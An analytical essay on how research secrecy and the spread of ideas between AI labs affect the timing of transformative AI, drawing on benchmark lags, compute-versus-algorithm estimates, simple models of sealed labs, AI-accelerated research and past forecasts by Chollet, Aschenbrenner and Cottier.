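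A small gap between models can also hide a large difference in what their developers know. A developer that trains its model on a competitor's answers can raise its scores without learning how the competitor built the better model. Two labs' models may also score the same when each lab has found improvements the other lacks, and the labs would still gain by pooling their ideas, as in Kaarel's scenario.

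Comparing closed labs with each other reduces the problem of compute, since the largest ones have more similar budgets. Relative to the trend in the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index since 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, and xAI from 1 month behind to 11.5 months behind. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The companies' released models give no sign that any of them has secrets that would put it years ahead.

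However, companies do not release every model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public when it announced the model in September. Leaving that model out would not change the measured lead, because two public models scored higher. But a company could have a stronger model unknown to outsiders, perhaps one it already uses for its own research, and the true gap would then be larger than any of these estimates.

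### How ideas get out

People take what they know with them when they change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, found that founders of American AI companies come mostly from leading labs and large technology firms. It also found that, over four decades, other firms absorbed 60% to 80% of the AI companies that failed, which kept some of their knowledge in use.

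Recent departures have included very senior people. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. By August, Lin's start-up was worth about $2 billion but had no product, according to Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a company founded with other former senior Google employees, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Investors who pay this much before there is a product must highly value what the founders know and can do.

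These records show that people move often, but not which secrets they take with them. A researcher can remember that a method worked and roughly how, but probably not all the settings and code. Moves from universities to companies may even slow the spread of ideas, because the public will see less of the researchers' work if their new employers publish less than universities do. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

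The spread of ideas through papers and code is easier to trace. Cottier found that Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published software for training large models, made up a significant part of the code behind models from Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international BigScience project. Nvidia had a commercial reason to release it, because people who use it are likely to buy Nvidia's chips. Even if the leading labs stop publishing, chipmakers, universities and labs behind the leaders will probably keep publishing papers and code, since their interests are different.

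Training on a rival's outputs can spread abilities very quickly. In November 2024 the academic group that had tried to copy o1 reported that an existing model, after training on tens of thousands of long solutions collected from o1, beat o1-preview on a mathematics competition. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to judge how much this had helped. Because the copied model has to exist first, copying outputs may have less effect on when transformative AI first arrives than on how soon other labs follow. It could still bring the first arrival forward if it allowed more labs to work at the frontier.

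There is less public evidence of theft. When Cottier looked in 2022, a security specialist at Anthropic could not think of a case of someone stealing a trained model, and the only example anyone offered was a security exercise at Microsoft. The New York Times later reported that in early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems that held its models. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems. Thieves try not to be noticed, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

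Rivals can also benefit just from knowing that something works. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, and that knowing about it sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval from one to 18 months. One researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had probably moved other labs toward similar work about a year early. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at DeepMind, said the lab had already started building larger language models, but GPT-3 gave the effort a push.

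A company cannot easily hide what a product can do while selling it. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but anyone could see that a model could do much better at mathematics by reasoning for longer. Other labs learned from this where to look, and their researchers could argue more easily for the money to do it. A company could also keep a model's existence secret, but it would have to give up the revenue from selling it, and rumours may still get out. Journalists seem to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it.

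### How much private knowledge is worth

Publishing leading companies' secrets would help their rivals a great deal if those companies owed their position mainly to secrets, but much less if they owed it mainly to compute. Comparing many models can help separate these explanations. When models from every developer improve without using more compute, the cause is probably shared progress. A company whose models keep doing better than others of the same age with the same compute probably knows something its rivals do not.

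*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributed differences in performance to compute, shared algorithmic progress, technology specific to each developer, and factors unique to individual models. It found clear evidence that some developers have private advantages. These were most visible in smaller models that perform well for their training compute, where private technology and shared progress contributed equally to the efficiency gains. Private technology mattered less for the most capable models.

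This suggests that releasing one leading lab's methods would change the ranking of frontier labs less than giving its rivals more compute would. However, an advantage in small models can still affect when transformative AI arrives. Labs test ideas on small models before using them in large ones, so a company that can train small models cheaply can run more experiments with the same budget.

The statistical split may also miss secrets that several labs share. Suppose three leading companies have each discovered the same trick and none has published it. The trick gives none of them an advantage over the other two, so an analysis of those companies would count it as shared progress, even though publishing it could still help everyone else. The split therefore measures how unevenly knowledge is spread among developers, which can be quite different from how much of it is public.

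Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute many closed models used. If they guess too high, they will credit compute for gains that came from better methods. The companies that disclose least are the most likely to have valuable secrets, so the errors are probably largest for the companies whose methods matter most.

Past results may also be a poor guide to the value of future secrets. Most of the efficiency gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study came from two inventions, the Transformer and the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Researchers published both, so they appear as shared progress. If a company made an equally important discovery today and kept it secret, private knowledge could explain much more of the difference between developers.

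Even a moderate private advantage can put a company months ahead. Ho and others estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, so a company whose secrets double its efficiency is about eight months ahead in methods. A rival with twice as much compute could still train an equally good model immediately, but it would pay twice as much for each comparable experiment.

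### A reasonable range for the lag

Most of this evidence is consistent with an important idea taking three months to a year to spread between well-funded labs when its effects are visible in a released model. Six months is a reasonable single estimate. The lower end of the range is close to the time between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's first reasoning models, and to the smallest gaps between open-weight and closed models. The upper end allows for the work OpenAI did before it showed o1 to the public, and for the larger gaps on private benchmarks. A group without much compute or engineering experience would take longer.

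The range could be too high because most of the measurements include not only the time followers take to learn the idea but also the time they take to obtain chips, train a model and decide when to release it. A lab may have understood a competitor's method months before it had a model that showed this. Small tricks may also spread in weeks through conversations and new employees without measurably changing benchmark results.

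The estimated lag between a leader and its rivals could be too low because the measurements mostly start when a company releases a model, which may be long after it found the idea. They also include only capabilities that rivals have already matched, so they leave out secrets that no rival has matched yet, which could be the most valuable. Followers may also have copied a leader's outputs without learning how to make the next improvement.

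The range is least reliable for methods that users cannot detect in the product, such as ways of choosing training data or keeping very large training runs stable, because a successful product gives rivals less help in finding them. AI secrets are unlikely to last the 16 years that IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret, but a few could outlast the range by years. Most of the evidence also comes from ideas found when developers published more, so the lag for new ideas may already be longer.

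## What the idea models omit: compute, scale and automated research

Keeping an idea secret delays transformative AI only while a shortage of ideas is holding developers back. Developers also need compute, and their supply of it has grown quickly whether or not they publish their research. AI systems now do part of the research, so a lab's progress depends increasingly on the models it already has.

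### How much of progress comes from ideas

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares ideas with compute by measuring both in the same units, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a given capability counts the same as doubling the hardware.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress start at about threefold a year, and the highest they cite is sixfold, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) separately count improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic informally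 estimated these at a further threefold a year.

If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple its effect each year, progress is equivalent to twelve times as much compute each year, and a thousandfold improvement takes 2.8 years. If secrecy means that a threefold gain from better methods takes 18 months instead of 12, the thousandfold improvement takes 3.3 years. The total wait is 17% longer, although the gains from better methods take 50% longer, because compute still grows fourfold a year.

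In general, let *S* be the slowdown factor for ideas and *f* the share of progress that comes from ideas, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Then

Slowdown of progress as a whole = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Share from ideas | Longer wait if *S* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 44% | 17% |
| 4× | 6× | 56% | 23% |
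| 4.5× | 9× | 59% | 25% |
| None | 3× | 100% | 50% |

Ideas may account for a larger share of progress than the first three rows suggest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated this training compute, so their estimates may also overstate compute's contribution to progress. If ideas supplied four-fifths of progress, the same secrecy would make the wait 36% longer. Kaplan was writing about one company, though, and another might depend more on larger training runs.

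### When no amount of compute can replace an idea

The calculation assumes that developers can make up for a missing idea with more hardware, which by definition they can't do for a key idea. If transformative AI needs both a certain amount of compute and a set of key ideas, it arrives when both are ready.

The table shows how the average wait depends on when enough compute becomes available. It assumes five ideas that must be found in sequence, a field that would find one a year if it shared everything, and two equal labs that share nothing.

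| Enough compute available | Years, open | Years, sealed | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| In 5 years | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 years |
| In 10 years | 10.0 | 10.4 | 5 months |

If sufficient compute is ten years away, even a secretive field will usually have the ideas in time. Secrecy could still cause a delay, because the sealed labs might have bad luck and still be searching in year ten. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed, in which case sharing them would bring forward the date when there is enough compute.

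Compute therefore usually reduces how much secrecy slows progress. The exception is a field that has enough hardware and lacks only ideas, where the slowdown factors apply in full. AI would be in that position if larger training runs can't solve the problems Hassabis lists as unsolved, such as continual learning.

### Repeated experiments

Compute also helps researchers find ideas, because they need it to test which ones work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies put a lot of their total compute into experiments, some of which closed labs may be repeating.

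The fixed-rate model leaves out part of this waste because it assumes that researchers learn nothing from failure. Suppose that 100 changes to a training method look promising, but only one works, and labs can identify it only by testing. Labs that share every result never test the same change twice, so they find the right one after about 50 tests on average. Two sealed labs that work through the list in separate random orders need about 68 tests between them, which takes a third longer. With four sealed labs, the search takes about 60% longer than with sharing, even though only one idea is missing.

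Real labs probably overlap more than this, since they are likely to test the most promising changes first. Outsiders can't measure the overlap, because companies rarely publish failed experiments.

Pooling two labs' hardware also less than doubles the speed of research when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster allows only more experiments in each round. If most of the delay comes from waiting for results, secrecy slows research less than the number of repeated tests suggests.

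A shortage of compute makes secrecy harder to offset by hiring. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes both people and AI:

Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour without adding compute speeds up progress by only 46%, because the extra researchers compete for the same machines. In the basic model, with two sealed labs and five sequential ideas, secrecy had to attract 51% more researchers to match the speed of openness. With this formula and fixed compute, it would have to more than double the number of researchers.

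By the same reasoning, openness is more robust to losing researchers. If compute stayed the same, openness would have to drive away just over half of them to lose its advantage. If lower expected profits made investors cut spending on both researchers and compute, losing about a third of each would eliminate the advantage.

Labs would probably find other uses for any compute they saved by sharing results. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems. Over the next week, the share of its reinforcement-learning hardware assigned to models of that class fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

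### Ideas that pay off only in large training runs

Some ideas are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM is the best-measured example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 91 times at the scale of the first Transformer in 2017.

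A small laboratory could still have noticed a sixfold gain. A technique that saves 2% in a small run and 50% in a large one would be much harder to find, because the 2% would look like chance. Other techniques solve problems that small developers never have. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods behind the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One of them prevented sudden jumps in error throughout training on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Someone who trains on a thousandth as much text may never see such a jump.

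Publishing an idea that only a few companies can afford to use could still bring the first success forward almost as much as if everyone could use it, because those companies are the most likely to succeed first. Withholding the idea from everyone else would delay that success only slightly.

Scale also makes secrets last longer, because fewer groups can rediscover them. Suppose 100 groups can run the small experiments needed to find one idea, but only four can run the large experiments needed to find another. If one group keeps each idea secret and every group is equally likely to succeed in a given year, outsiders will rediscover the first idea 33 times as fast, since 99 groups are looking for it instead of three. Scale therefore increases how much secrecy among the largest labs slows progress, even though keeping ideas from smaller labs slows it less.

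Scale also complicates the split between compute and ideas. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger, even without new ideas. Analysts may count this as algorithmic progress, but secrecy can't slow it, because the Transformer is already public. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from using old public ideas in larger runs. If compute grows fourfold a year and secrecy slows progress from new ideas by a factor of 1.5, it would lengthen the wait by 8%, compared with 17% if the whole gain came from new ideas.

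Sources disagree about how much of the measured gain works this way. The forum commenter objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the smaller changes and left out many that the Chinese developers had published. Genewein and colleagues also attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. If those improvements work equally well at any scale, secrecy could slow most of the gain.

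### Ideas that become harder to find

The fixed-rate model assumes that a given number of researchers will take the same expected time to find each idea. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity falls over time. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

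Suppose the same happens with the remaining ideas in AI, and each takes twice as long to find as the one before. If a pooled field takes a year on average to find the first idea, it takes an average of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years to find five in sequence. Two equal sealed labs take about 42.5 years. The slowdown factor is 1.37, lower than the 1.51 for five equally hard ideas, but secrecy adds 11.5 years instead of 2.5.

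The factor falls because the last idea takes more than half the total time, and the lab that finds it has no need to share it. The number of years lost rises because everything takes longer. If a forecaster already knew the open field would take five years in total, rising difficulty would reduce the delay from 2.5 years to about 1.9.

Leaks therefore save more time when ideas are hard. If every idea leaked within six months, the delay would still be at most two years, however hard the ideas were. Without leaks, the sealed labs in this example lose more than five times that.

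Growth in the research workforce has the opposite effect. If the field doubled its effort each time ideas became twice as hard to find, each idea would take the same time as the last and the original tables would apply. AI companies might achieve such growth without hiring anyone, by giving more of the work to AI.

### What AI does in research now

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them on average than at any time since records began in January 2025, though the company's compute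 had grown a lot too.

These figures measure activity rather than discoveries, and OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

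Jaffe and Sherburn tested a skill closer to having ideas. In TasteVal, an AI model designs experiments for an open-ended research problem and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight problems and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

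Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much compute to reach the same scores, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the best answer they can find hasn't improved as much. The tasks also gave quick feedback and came with the problem already chosen, so they didn't test whether models can notice a problem that nobody has stated, which a key idea may require.

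### How much AI has sped up research

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

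Tadepalli thinks AI directly causes less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and the extra compute causes some of the acceleration too. If so, a lab that couldn't get more hardware would gain less from the same AI.

The comparison period also matters, because METR compared the recent pace with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already unusually fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress across the leading models accelerated by about 90% from April 2024, around when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. A new method can therefore speed up a whole field without AI doing the research, and the method behind OpenAI's o1 reached other labs within months.

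METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The drop might mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals, but METR offered other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

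Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic had not released. Data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Without data on the unreleased models, rivals and forecasters have a harder time telling how quickly a leading lab is moving.

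A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much a better model helps researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal.

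### A lab that speeds itself up

In the fixed-rate model, finding an idea brings a lab closer to transformative AI but does not make its researchers any faster. With automated research, a lab that finds a better training method can use it to build a better model, then use that model for research, without releasing it, to find the next idea sooner.

Suppose each idea a lab finds doubles its own research speed. A pooled field that finds the first of five sequential ideas in a year needs six months for the second, three for the third and so on. It finds all five in about 1.9 years. Two equal sealed labs need about 2.7 years, so secrecy adds roughly nine months. When research speed is constant, secrecy adds two and a half years.

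The slowdown factor is 1.37, the same as when each idea is twice as hard as the last, because a lab faces the same relative waits in reverse order. If ideas became harder at the same rate as AI made research faster, the two effects would cancel and the factor would return to 1.51.

Small leads matter more when each idea speeds up research. The lab that finds the first of the five ideas wins 64% of the time if research speed is constant and 80% of the time if each idea doubles the lab's speed. A lab could therefore have a strong reason to keep an idea secret even when secrecy hardly changes the date of the first success.

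### Whether the leader speeds up alone

In the example, both labs have the same opportunity to speed up their own research. In practice, one lab may have a much better AI model for research than the others. The effect of sharing then depends on whether publication gives the other labs a similar model or only the ideas that the model helped find.

Suppose the leading lab does 40% of the field's research, and an unreleased model then multiplies its speed. If the leader published its ideas but rivals couldn't build a comparable model, they would keep working at their old speed. The leader would then be doing most of the field's research, and losing the rivals' contribution would delay progress only slightly. If publication let everyone build such a model, the whole field would speed up, and the leader would still account for only 40% of what an open field could do.

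As before, secrecy can multiply the expected wait by at most one divided by the leader's share. The table shows this limit for both cases.

| Speed-up from the leader's model | Limit if only the leader can have it | Limit if sharing gives it to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2× | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 5× | 1.30 | 2.50 |
| 10× | 1.15 | 2.50 |

If automated research brings a tenfold speed-up, secrecy could add at most 15% to the wait for transformative AI if only the leader can have the model, but up to 150% if sharing would have given it to everyone. The average delay would be lower. The leader is faster in both cases, so transformative AI would probably arrive sooner than without automated research, even if the labs shared nothing.

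Which case applies depends heavily on compute. A rival that knows how to build the leader's model still has to train it and run many copies, so a published method may not help a company that is short of chips. But scarce compute also limits how far the leader can get ahead. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labour with the same compute makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. The maximum delay when only the leader has the model is then 42% rather than 15%, because the rivals' compute remains a larger part of what the field could use.

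AI that chooses better experiments could ease this constraint by getting more out of each hour of computing. The 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal is an example. A lab that kept such a model to itself could pull ahead without buying more hardware.

The effect of the diffusion lag also depends on how fast research is accelerating. Suppose rivals are always six months behind the leader's research model. If each generation of models doubles research speed and arrives a year after the last, the leader does research 1.4 times as fast as they do. If research speed doubled every three months, as efficiency on TasteVal has, the same lag would make the leader four times as fast. So a lag that hardly matters now could decide the race later, even if ideas still spread as quickly as they do now.

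Once the leader releases its model, rivals can also use it for their own research or train on its answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A leader that sells its best model therefore passes some of its speed-up on to rivals even if it publishes nothing, but rivals lose that benefit if the leader uses the model only for its own research.

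Anthropic seems to think its knowledge would help other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to be cautious, so this doesn't show how large the effect would be. But the redactions would make little sense if rivals lacked the compute or skill to use the information.

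The remaining work may also include steps that AI doesn't speed up. If people spend half the time needed for each idea deciding which problems matter, even an AI that did the rest instantly would only double the speed of research. A leader that previously did 40% of the field's research would then make 57% of its discoveries, and would still benefit from rivals' ideas. In OpenAI's description of its own research in 2026, people choose the directions and agents do much of the work, which is closer to this case than to a lab that no longer needs anyone else. If AI learns to choose the directions too, the leader could gain much more from working alone, and so could every rival that learned how to build the same system.

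## Forecasts and expert judgements about openness and timing

Several researchers have estimated the effect of openness without using a formal model, and their estimates range from a modest change in speed to a delay of five to ten years. Nobody can check these estimates directly, but enough time has passed to check some narrower forecasts about secrecy.

### From a modest effect to ten years

Bostrom expected marginal increases in openness to have a modest effect, which he didn't quantify. So much AI research was already public in 2017 that releasing a little more would have taught other developers little. This reasoning covers small changes in a fairly open field, so we can't infer from it what happens when leading developers stop describing their methods.

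In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now", and that developers meanwhile build the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it is safe to share them. The leading companies later stopped sharing much of their work, but largely to protect their commercial position.

In June 2024, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led other developers to stop publishing frontier research, and that it had started a wave of hype about large language models that drew people and money away from everything else. He considered these models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

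He did not say how much of the delay each cause accounted for. More openness would help only with the first, and could make the second worse, since detailed papers about language models make it easier for others to start working on them.

The claimed delay is hard to reconcile with an early date for AGI. Chollet said in 2024 that developers had shared everything in 2020. If AGI arrives in 2028, a five-year delay would mean that a more open field would have built it in 2023. A ten-year delay would be impossible, because it would put AGI in 2018, before the secrecy began. The delay would also be hard to reach if ideas leaked quickly. If every idea reached rivals within six months, secrecy could add five years only if at least 11 ideas were missing, each building on the last, and ten years only if at least 21 were.

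Chollet also said that AI had progressed faster in 2015 or 2016, with about a thousand times fewer people, because they explored more research directions. Taken literally, this means the average researcher became more than a thousand times less productive in under a decade. Even in computer chips, research productivity has fallen only about 18-fold since the early 1970s. Chollet was speaking off the cuff, and may have been judging progress by the variety of new ideas rather than by measured performance.

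Later events have mostly counted against the second cause. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, told Chollet that some researchers expected to add step-by-step reasoning to language models within a couple of years by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet disagreed, calling this "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI previewed o1 three months later, and DeepSeek soon showed that rewarding correct answers worked well.

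Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, to test for the abilities he thought language models lacked. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered $500,000 for the first system to solve 85% of the puzzles. Knoop expected this to take years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a version of the test, though it used far more computing power than the prize rules allowed.

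Language models could prove to be a detour if they stop short of AGI. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). On that view, the rush into language models may have postponed work on ideas the field now needs. But it also funded the computers researchers will use to test those ideas.

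The case of o1 gives a rough idea of how large the effect of the first cause could be. Journalists reported on OpenAI's reasoning project ten months before the company previewed the model. If OpenAI had published a working method then, others might have started up to ten months sooner. That is a lot of time for one paper to save, but a delay of five to ten years would require many such cases, each holding up the next.

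### Aschenbrenner's prediction of divergence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that secrecy would make developers' progress diverge. In the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that labs had built similar models because they all used the same published techniques. Labs were now running short of training data, he wrote, and each would have to find its own solution. He expected some to get stuck while others pulled ahead, and open-source projects to find it much harder to compete.

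In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that, unless their secrets leaked, a few American labs would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much compute, or more, probably within a couple of years. He estimated that growth in compute and better algorithms together made training about ten times as effective each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about one year of progress, and a hundredfold advantage about two.

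The gaps since then have mostly been smaller. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. On Aschenbrenner's figures, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having slightly less than four times as much compute, and some of the lead comes from America's larger supply of chips rather than from secrets.

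The leading American labs have stayed close in capability. FAR.AI, a research organisation, noted in *AI in 2025* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other during the year, although developers relied more on trade secrets.

Open-weight models have fallen a little further behind closed models on some measures, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the gap is still months rather than years. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks probably flatters its model, but a model two years behind would be unlikely to win on a third of them.

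*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), drafted with help from Claude, grades as wrong the prediction that open source would fade. A commenter objected that investors were still putting large sums into the leading companies, so they must believe in a proprietary advantage. The author agreed that a narrower prediction had held, because the best models were still proprietary. The author would reopen the question if the gap between open and proprietary models grew beyond about 18 months for two generations in a row.

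Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked. He called the labs' security dreadful and expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. But the gap would also be small if rivals had found the same ideas themselves or trained on the leaders' outputs, and public evidence can't separate these explanations very well. Which one is right matters a great deal for policy, but less for the date of the first success, since secrecy causes little delay if rivals soon get the ideas by any of these routes.

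### Cottier's forecast of less publication

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that, in every later year until transformative AI arrived, the three leading language-model developers would be more closed on average than they were that year. He thought companies would have more to lose from publishing as their models improved, including their lead over competitors, and that they might also want to avoid regulators' attention.

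The forecast has held so far, since OpenAI and Google have both become more secretive. It could still fail in a later year, so Cottier must have been more than 70% sure that it would hold for the first few years. Its success so far is therefore only modest evidence of his skill.

He was also 70% confident that, for at least five years, some developer able to match the best language models within a year would want to spread that ability deliberately. That forecast has held too, largely because of Chinese companies. He expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of developers with fewer resources, but some much smaller companies have come far closer.

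Cottier was forecasting publication, not the pace of research. Progress sped up while developers became more secretive, but they were also spending far more on compute. Secrecy therefore did not bring research to a halt, but the field might have moved even faster with more sharing.

### Withholding ideas to gain time

Some people who fear advanced AI want to delay it, and argue that researchers should keep their ideas private. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a published idea is more likely to help the larger group. Safety research also has more steps that must be done in sequence, so it benefits more from extra time. Because it is hard to tell in advance which insights will speed up AI, the strictest advocates would keep almost all of them private, including insights into how models work.

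Bostrom made the related argument that safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so more openness in AI research generally would mainly speed up non-safety work.

Other researchers with the same fears reply that ideas capable of speeding up AI are very rare. They say most papers make no difference, outsiders often don't know what the leading labs have already tried, and established researchers are too busy with their own plans to take up a stranger's. Labs have plenty of ideas but need experiments to find out which ones work. One of them makes an exception for someone who has found and successfully tested a way to make training more efficient, and says that person should think again before publishing.

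The advocates of silence answer that even a tiny delay is in the right direction. Suppose a researcher's idea has a 1% chance of being a key idea, and that others would find it six months later if the researcher kept quiet. Silence then delays transformative AI by at most two days on average. If a thousand researchers each withheld a different such idea, about ten would be key. The delay could reach five years if each of those ten had to be found before work on the next could begin, but could not exceed six months if all ten could be worked on in parallel.

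Safety researchers would also lose from closed publication, because they learn from each other's published work. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes, as a compromise, that developers publish their alignment methods (methods for making AI do what its developers intend), including code and training procedures, but keep their capabilities work private. Some methods fall into both categories, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

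Aschenbrenner also wanted labs to keep secrets, but his aim was to preserve an American lead. His precedent is the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. In 1940 American physicists withheld Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite could work in a reactor, and German physicists chose scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how far that choice set back the German program. Even if it was a major setback, it slowed a country that was behind, and there is no sign that it delayed the first bomb.

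Tighter security could also slow the leader. Aschenbrenner thought a 10% loss of speed was worth accepting. At that rate, five years of research would take about five years and seven months. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes a possible slowdown in which researchers have to wait for approval before running some experiments or using some tools, and so take much longer to learn from each attempt. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, similarly objected that a lockdown could stifle the innovation and collaboration that AGI requires.

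Jordan reasons in *Peter Jordan's quick takes* that better security could have the opposite effect by attracting investment, since investors should hesitate to fund an AGI that someone could steal. But Jordan also points out that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion despite the security of the time. Fear of theft doesn't seem to have deterred investors much.

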